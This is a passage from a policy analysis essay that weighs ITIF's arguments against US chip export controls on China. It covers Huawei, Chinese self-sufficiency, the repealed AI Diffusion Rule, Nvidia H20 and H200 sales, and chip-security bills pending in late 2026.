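Huawei held its position in network equipment but lost most of its phone business outside China. The controls prompted it to sell its Honor brand in 2020, which accounts for part of the decline in its phone business. By 2024 its total revenue had not fully recovered, and China's share of it had risen to 71 percent, from 59 percent in 2019. Balbontin notes that Huawei spent an average of 20 percent of its revenue on research between 2019 and 2023, more than most competitors. But that share also rises when revenue falls, and Huawei's research spending grew more slowly after the controls than before.

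Without controls, Huawei would probably have kept designing advanced chips and paying TSMC to make them. In 2018 the two companies produced one of the first 7 nm phone chips. Five years later, Huawei returned to advanced phones with another 7 nm chip, this time made by SMIC, when TSMC was already making 3 nm chips. Controls therefore seem to have set Huawei's hardware back by years. They also gave SMIC an important customer that might otherwise have stayed with TSMC. Balbontin is right that the controls did not put Huawei out of business, but the claim in the study's subtitle that they "helped" the company is hard to reconcile with its lost phone sales.

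### Whether controls speed up self-sufficiency

China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. Ezell called it "a canard" that controls had started the effort, pointing out that China made chips its top priority for industrial innovation in 2013 and in 2014 planned $150 billion in investment. He saw some evidence that controls had since added urgency. ITIF made a stronger claim in October 2023, that controls bring forward the date when China becomes self-sufficient.

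Gregory Allen's study of equipment makers for CSIS supports Ezell's version. A Chinese government plan from 2015 had already set targets for replacing foreign machines, including domestic EUV lithography by 2030. Allen says the effort became more urgent in April 2018, when Washington cut off American chips to ZTE, another Chinese telecom company. Fear of future controls led YMTC to put more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, to work on removing American technology in 2019, three years before Washington added the company to the Entity List.

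But in 2023 Chinese companies supplied only 9.6 percent of the equipment that fabs in China bought, or about 15 percent by another estimate, and nearly all of it was for legacy chips. Allen found that research spending at China's eight largest listed equipment makers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. He suggests that the 2022 rules made progress harder by cutting off American parts and expertise, though Chinese fabs may also have bought fewer domestic machines because they were stockpiling foreign ones.

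Allen also points to industries without controls. China came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them, although the United States never restricted that equipment. Tesla trained Chinese suppliers that now serve its competitors. So free trade does not reliably keep China dependent on American companies. These examples weaken ITIF's assumption that selling more to China slows its domestic rivals, though, as Allen acknowledges, they don't prove that controls would have worked in solar cells or cars.

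The best evidence for ITIF's position comes from the 2007 controls on goods with possible military uses. Liu and colleagues found that the affected Chinese importers raised research spending by 49.1 percent and patent applications by 41.3 percent, relative to the comparison group. Among Chinese suppliers of the same goods, patents in the restricted technologies rose by 361 percent, although that was an increase of only 0.07 patents per supplier.

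When Liu and colleagues matched each affected company with a similar unaffected one, the increase in patents remained, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. The affected companies' sales fell by 3.4 percent and their capital by 5.7 percent. The study also cannot show how long the effect lasted or whether the patents led to products as good as the lost imports, so a company that does more research because it can no longer buy what it needs may still fall behind.

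Other researchers at CSIS are closer to ITIF's view. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that controls have made limited progress towards their goals but have clearly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance. Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman, also of CSIS, replied to critics in *Back & Forth 5* that China's progress should be compared with how fast it would have advanced without controls. They believe controls have given the United States more time, but add that this time is valuable only if the country uses it to invest and innovate.

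### Chinese chips and AI in late 2026

China can now make advanced AI chips in large numbers. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole*, published in June 2026, estimates that China's several hundred DUV machines will almost certainly be able to print millions of high-end logic dies this year. A die is the piece of silicon inside a chip's package, and Huawei combines these dies into AI processors. This vindicates ITIF's October 2023 warning that low yields (a high share of defective chips) would not stop China, because the government would cover the cost while factories improved.

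China is not self-sufficient in chips, however. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told a House subcommittee in November 2025 that every Huawei chip depends on ASML's DUV machines. In his testimony, *Export Control Loopholes* (Ball, 2025), he said that China's rapid progress came partly from gaps in the controls. The Netherlands still allowed ASML to sell some DUV machines for legacy chips, and Chinese companies stockpiled them or moved them to advanced production. If Ball is right, China's new chips are evidence that the controls were incomplete, not that they could never have worked.

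Chinese AI developers also remain short of computing power. David Feith told the Senate in June 2026 that China has less computing power than the United States and its allies, that it is of lower quality, and that this is China's main chokepoint in AI. Brookings' *Competing AI Strategies for the US and China* puts China's best models several months or more behind American ones and attributes the shortage of computing power to both export controls and limited capital. The lag in models is much shorter than the five-year lag Ezell found in chip manufacturing. Chinese developers have evidently made up for much of their disadvantage in chips, whether through better methods, rented computing power or smuggled hardware.

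Controls can therefore delay Chinese chipmaking by years but Chinese AI by much less. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) similarly concludes that controls can slow China in chips but cannot secure lasting American leadership.

### Weapons and leverage

ITIF argued in October 2023 that the United States gained little militarily from delaying China's progress. Citing the RAND Corporation, it wrote that most weapons do not use the restricted chips and that China's weapons were already sophisticated. It allowed for exceptions, such as the supercomputers that model nuclear explosions.

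This is a good objection to the idea that controls keep advanced chips out of Chinese missiles. But the 2022 rules targeted AI and supercomputing, which can help a military without being inside a weapon. Brookings notes that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for attack and defence. Girishankar and Borman add that the Chinese government has a declared policy of turning commercial advances into military ones. On this view, how many weapons contain advanced chips matters less than what AI will do for planning, intelligence and weapons design. That benefit is hard to measure, and ITIF can reasonably ask for more evidence than the government has given.

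ITIF also argued that controls weaken Washington's leverage. As long as China depends on American chips, Washington can threaten to cut them off if China attacks another country, but that threat is weaker if China makes its own. Marco Macchiavelli, a finance professor who co-wrote the New York Fed study of lost sales, agrees, calling controls a "self-inflicted wound" for a country that wants to keep its leverage.

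This leverage lasts only while China stays dependent, and China had been trying to end its dependence since well before 2018. After the action against ZTE, Chinese companies had good reason to expect that Washington would use its power again. Allen concludes that no American policy could now persuade China to give up the effort. Waiting for a crisis to impose controls would also let China stockpile chips and machines beforehand. ITIF's point still holds to some extent for products that China has not yet tried hard to replace, because a threat to cut them off could still work.

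ITIF estimates lost sales but not the value of the time gained by delaying China, so its estimates cannot show that the losses outweigh the benefits of a delay. Supporters of controls describe the security benefits without a comparable estimate of their size.

### The controls that ITIF would accept

ITIF has never opposed all controls. In ITIF's *Moore's Law Under Attack* (2021), Ezell urged the United States to agree on controls with six partners that make chips or chipmaking equipment, rather than act alone: Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The seven would decide together which items to restrict and how to license them, outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses.

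Ezell repeated the plan in 2024. He added that controls should cover only a few products or true chokepoints, such as chipmaking equipment, and that Congress should pay to help allies modernise their export laws. The October 2023 post had also proposed that Washington restrict only what China cannot copy soon, and relax each control as China gets close to making the item itself. The argument was that by then a ban would deny China little but would protect Chinese manufacturers from American competition.

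Balbontin takes a stricter view, that controls should be imposed "jointly with allies, or not at all". His main example is Teradyne, an American maker of machines that test chips. When controls stopped it from supplying Huawei, its Japanese rival Advantest took the business. Advantest's share of the world market rose from 43 percent in 2020 to 58 percent in 2024, while Teradyne's fell by roughly as much. Balbontin doesn't separate the loss of Huawei from other causes of this shift, but the case shows how a control can cost an American company sales without denying China the product.

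Ball described the same problem to Congress. American companies could not sell many advanced tools to Chinese fabs, while Tokyo Electron could sell equivalent ones. He called this situation "the worst of both worlds". But he wants to close the gaps, first through diplomacy and, if that fails, by using the Foreign Direct Product Rule to restrict the foreign tools too. The MATCH Act, a bill that CNAS (2026) supports, would likewise require allies to align their controls or face unilateral American action.

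Balbontin's rule would give every major supplier country a veto. It might also have prevented some of the cooperation ITIF wants, because the United States acted first in October 2022 and then reached an agreement with Japan and the Netherlands in 2023. Ezell made an exception for the Entity List, a unilateral tool he wanted Washington to keep using against companies guilty of serious trade secret theft.

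ITIF has lately become more open about wanting to hold China back. In 2024, Omaar concluded that the United States should concentrate on its own lead because stifling China would not stop its progress in the long run. *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2* (Atkinson, Balbontin and colleagues, March 2026) argued that improving American competitiveness was not enough and that the United States must also slow China's advance. Ezell was one of its four authors.

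The remaining disagreement is largely about which products count as chokepoints. ITIF accepts controls on chipmaking equipment but has objected to controls on chips themselves. Yet Omaar wrote in 2024 that China depended entirely on the United States and its allies for advanced AI chips, which would have made those chips a chokepoint by ITIF's test. Huawei's growing output reduces that dependence each year, which under ITIF's time limit would be a reason to relax the controls. Supporters of controls conclude instead that Washington should cut off the machines Huawei's output depends on.

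## The AI Diffusion Rule and the dispute over chip sales since its repeal

In the last week of the Biden administration, on 13 January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses for exports of advanced AI chips to the whole world rather than only to China and some other countries. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but the Trump administration announced the rule's repeal on 13 May. Because companies never had to follow the rule's limits, nobody can check ITIF's predictions about those limits against results.

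### How the rule worked

The rule divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, formed the top tier, and companies based there could buy advanced chips almost freely. About two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, formed the bottom tier, where BIS kept its existing strict limits. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) puts the number of countries in the middle tier at about 150.

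Middle-tier countries could get chips in four ways, each with its own limit. BIS set most of these limits in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power, because some chips are far more powerful than others. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, cites a White House estimate that 26.9 million TPP equals roughly 1,700 advanced chips. At that rate, the basic cap of 790 million TPP per country over three years comes to about 50,000 chips.

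| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit |
|---|---|
| Small orders, without a licence | About 1,700 chips a year for each buyer |
| Ordinary licences | About 50,000 chips for each country from 2025 to 2027 |
| Approved data centre companies from the middle tier | Up to about 320,000 chips through 2027, with a separate limit for each company in each country |
| Approved data centre companies from the top tier | 7 percent of a company's AI computing power in any one middle-tier country, and 25 percent outside the top tier as a whole |

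Only ordinary licences counted towards the country cap. BIS would normally approve applications until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards. Approved American companies had to keep at least half of their advanced chips in the United States, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) reports that BIS set the limits for middle-tier data centre companies about 12 months behind what it thought the most advanced models would require. To stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad, BIS gave easier access to chips only on the condition that they not be rented to those companies.

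The rule also created the first export controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. These covered closed weights, which the developer does not publish, for models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. American and allied companies could still store such weights in middle-tier countries if they met security conditions. BIS exempted open weights, which anyone can download, and any closed model less powerful than the best open one.

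### Castro's objections

Daniel Castro responded for ITIF the same day, arguing that the rule would force countries to choose between the United States and China, and that many might choose China because only the United States was threatening to cut them off. "Cut off" overstates the rule's effect, since a middle-tier country could still obtain hundreds of thousands of chips through approved companies. But governments had reason to worry about later years. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explained that the agency would not set amounts beyond the first three years because security needs and the industry were changing.

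Brookings agreed with Castro on this point. It expected countries such as India, Brazil, Israel and the United Arab Emirates to look for chips outside American control and to form closer technology ties with China. It also calculated that an approved American company could use 21 of its 25 percentage points in three large countries, leaving little for the rest of the middle tier.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) made similar objections in April. It pointed out that India and Luxembourg had the same cap, and that one large cloud company could use up a whole country's share. It also objected that BIS had put more than 20 NATO allies, including Poland and Czechia, in the middle tier, though the correct number is 19. The association funds ITIF and represents companies that would have lost sales, so support from Brookings carries more weight than the association's.

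However, China could not have replaced American suppliers in 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips that year, twice the highest public estimate. Even at that volume, Huawei's chips would have provided only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. That figure would fall to 2 percent in 2027, even with Huawei making five times as many chips. Chinese developers were also short of chips, so Huawei had few to export.

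The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to check whether foreign suppliers could offer enough comparable products before it restricted American ones. The rule would probably have passed that test in 2025. Castro's warning is more plausible over a decade, but BIS could have raised the caps as Chinese production grew. ITIF itself had proposed in 2023 that Washington relax controls as China caught up.

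Castro wrote that every dollar spent on Chinese chips instead of American ones moves money from American research to China. A cap has this effect only if buyers can find Chinese chips. If they can't, they buy fewer chips or rent computing power elsewhere, so American companies may lose revenue but Chinese chipmakers don't gain it.

Castro also objected that BIS had controlled closed weights but not open ones. Castro argued that this burdened American companies that keep their weights private, while foreign competitors could use open models and the risk would remain. But the rule exempted closed models weaker than those freely available for download, so companies would not have needed a licence to export them. This answers much of the objection about the burden on American companies. The rule also covered closed models that foreign companies trained on chips made with US technology, although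 Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce this abroad.

BIS exempted open weights because it judged that the benefits of publishing them "currently outweigh the risks", as quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Export law also exempted published technology already. But the essay concludes that the exemptions made the controls "largely symbolic", which supports Castro's view that they did little about the risk. The controls could protect only the lead that the best closed models had over the best open ones. If open models are a few months behind, a country that cannot get the closed weights has to wait only that long for an open model as good.

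### The case for the rule

Lastly, Castro claimed that the first chip controls had been misguided and that the new rule made the mistake worse. Supporters of the rule thought the first controls had worked. Anthropic, an ITIF donor, disagreed with ITIF about the rule. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) urged the government to keep and strengthen the rule.

Anthropic pointed out that Huawei's newest chip delivered half as much computing power per watt as Nvidia's GB200. Nvidia's chips had improved by 167 percent on this measure since 2020, and Huawei's by 14 percent since 2019. Anthropic expected the gap to grow, so that by 2027 countries limited to older chips might pay ten times as much to train a model. It warned that delaying the rule would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries. It also feared that, without strong controls, AI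 data centres would move abroad, as solar panel and battery production had.

Anthropic cited figures from the research group Epoch AI as evidence that controls were slowing China. Since late 2021, American developers had increased the computing power they used for training fivefold each year, compared with threefold for Chinese developers. But this slowdown began almost a year before the October 2022 controls, so those controls cannot explain all of it. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, provided more direct evidence when he said that the chip embargo was the company's main constraint and that Chinese developers might need up to four times as much computing power to match American results. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the controls.

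The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, was less attached to the rule itself. In its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*, IAPS argued that controls had raised China's costs but that poor enforcement had weakened them. Smugglers had moved large numbers of chips into China, and TSMC had reportedly made enough dies for a million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors despite the sanctions. IAPS wanted a simpler replacement that would verify where chips were and penalise countries that let them be diverted. It also acknowledged that broad rules can hinder legitimate trade. The chip industry wanted a simpler rule too, but disagreed with IAPS about how much it should restrict.

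### Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips

BIS announced the repeal in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), giving reasons similar to Castro's. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. ITIF does not appear to have published a response to the repeal, but it soon took a position on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China.

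The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, which cost the company $5.5 billion according to Lim (2025), in *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban*. On 15 July Nvidia announced that it would resume sales. In a statement that day, Castro (2025), in *Allowing Nvidia's H20 Sales to China Strengthens U.S. AI Leadership*, called the decision "a welcome course correction". Nvidia had built the chip to comply with the controls, so blocking it anyway showed companies that they couldn't rely on the rules.

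Opponents were more concerned about what the chip could do. The House Select Committee on China, in *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia China Review*, described the H20 as significantly better than anything Chinese companies mass-produced, especially in the memory that matters for running AI models. The committee also believed H20 chips had been instrumental in DeepSeek's R1 model. FDD, another Washington think tank, warned in *Reversing Previous Restrictions, Washington Allows NVIDIA To Sell Advanced Chips to China* (2025) that China would use the chips for military AI while still pursuing self-sufficiency. Former officials who had served presidents of both parties called the April ban "the right one" in a letter reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025). Castro's point about predictability is fair,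 but it supports writing better limits as much as selling the chip.

In December 2025 the administration also allowed sales of the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) backed the decision but opposed the government's plan to take 25 percent of the revenue, because that money could otherwise pay for research. ITIF noted that the H200 belonged to a generation of chips that Nvidia had introduced in 2022 and since replaced.

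Two of ITIF's other arguments conflict. ITIF wrote that China did not need the H200 because it already had about a quarter of the world's computing capacity, which was more than it could use. It also wrote that Chinese companies strongly wanted the chip, and that selling it would keep China "on the hook". A country with plenty of good computing power would not depend on American suppliers. If the spare capacity consists of weaker chips, Chinese companies might still want the H200, but then the chip would give them something they lack.

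ITIF's argument about software is better. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's computing platform. Switching to Huawei's alternative takes time and money, and developers who switch may not come back.

BIS now decides on H200 licences case by case, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*. CSIS also reports a concern that making H200 chips for China would use manufacturing capacity that Nvidia needs for American customers. In that case, sales to China would partly replace other sales and add less money for research than ITIF expects.

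### The bills before Congress in late 2026

US intelligence agencies reportedly suspected that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had used a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to gather information for China. In an ITIF post on 12 November 2026, *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, Castro (2026) warned Congress not to respond with restrictions that would weaken American chipmakers.

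Castro discussed three bills:

- The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreign customers who use restricted American technology through cloud services. Castro considered this a legitimate concern but feared that a broad law would burden ordinary cloud business.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act would require licences for certain chip exports to countries of concern and give Congress advance notice, so that it could block a sale by joint resolution. Castro objected that politics could then stop sales that met every existing requirement.
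- The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify whether exported chips had been diverted.

Castro preferred targeted enforcement to sweeping new restrictions. The Chip Security Act seems closer to that preference than Castro acknowledged, because officials can't act against smugglers without knowing where the chips are. The version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among methods such as site inspections and signals that reveal a chip's location. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the inspections are too weak, since a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move its chips first.

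In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, disputes this. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, Nvidia's representatives told him they could track the chips, though never in writing. Nvidia did not comment.

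The Megaspeed case shows both the appeal and the weakness of targeted enforcement. Megaspeed bought about $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware, and in 2024 American inspectors reportedly found some of it still in boxes at a site in Malaysia. The company denies wrongdoing. BIS added it and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List on 23 November. But Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the Commerce Department had stalled the listing for months, even though other senior officials wanted it. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse Washington of "aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit".

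BIS (2026) released a rule on remote access three days after Castro's post, without waiting for Congress. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres abroad now need a licence to provide Chinese companies with significant computing power from advanced American chips. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. All five countries had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier, and that rule had also tried to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. Eighteen months after the repeal, BIS had restored part of what ITIF opposed, though without caps for each country.

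### What permission to sell is worth

The Chinese government has repeatedly discouraged companies from buying the chips that ITIF wants US firms to sell. ITIF reported that Beijing banned purchases from Nvidia in September 2025, soon after Washington cleared the H20. Castro added that the authorities reportedly told state-funded data centres to use domestic chips that November, and discouraged purchases of the H200 in January 2026.

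ITIF argued that the American ban "had been achieving exactly what China wanted", because Beijing cares more about its own chipmakers than about getting the best chips. That priority explains China's purchase ban, but it fits poorly with the trade talks. According to Export Compliance Daily, Washington agreed to lift the H20 controls as part of a deal with Beijing, which suggests that Chinese negotiators saw some value in the option to buy them.

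That option is more useful to Beijing than to Nvidia. China can admit American chips while its own are scarce and shut them out once it makes enough, so American companies would sell the most when China most needs their chips and still lose the market later. Whenever Beijing blocks purchases, US controls cost American companies less than ITIF estimates, because those sales wouldn't have happened anyway.

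Castro responds that the Chinese government wants domestic chipmakers to take over the market, but the country's AI developers want the best hardware now and continue to seek Nvidia's most powerful chips, including through data centres abroad. If so, each purchase ban hurts China's own developers, and Beijing may be unwilling to enforce it fully. ITIF therefore urged Washington to negotiate for market access in trade talks. On this view, US permission to sell chips has some value, but how much depends on decisions in Beijing that Washington can influence only indirectly.

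Demand from Chinese companies outside China is harder for Beijing to redirect. Renting also leaves Washington with more leverage than selling, because an American cloud company can cut off a customer but Nvidia can't take back a chip. Rhodium Group compared a policy that directs this demand to American cloud companies with one that tightens controls on rentals, smuggling and H200 sales. The table shows the projected ratio of the United States' computing power to that of Chinese companies under each policy.

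| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If ITIF is right that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, Chinese production would grow fast under tighter controls and slowly under the looser policy. Under these projections, the United States would then have about five times as much computing power as China in 2030 with either policy. Tighter controls would give it a larger lead before then, while the looser policy would bring American companies more revenue.
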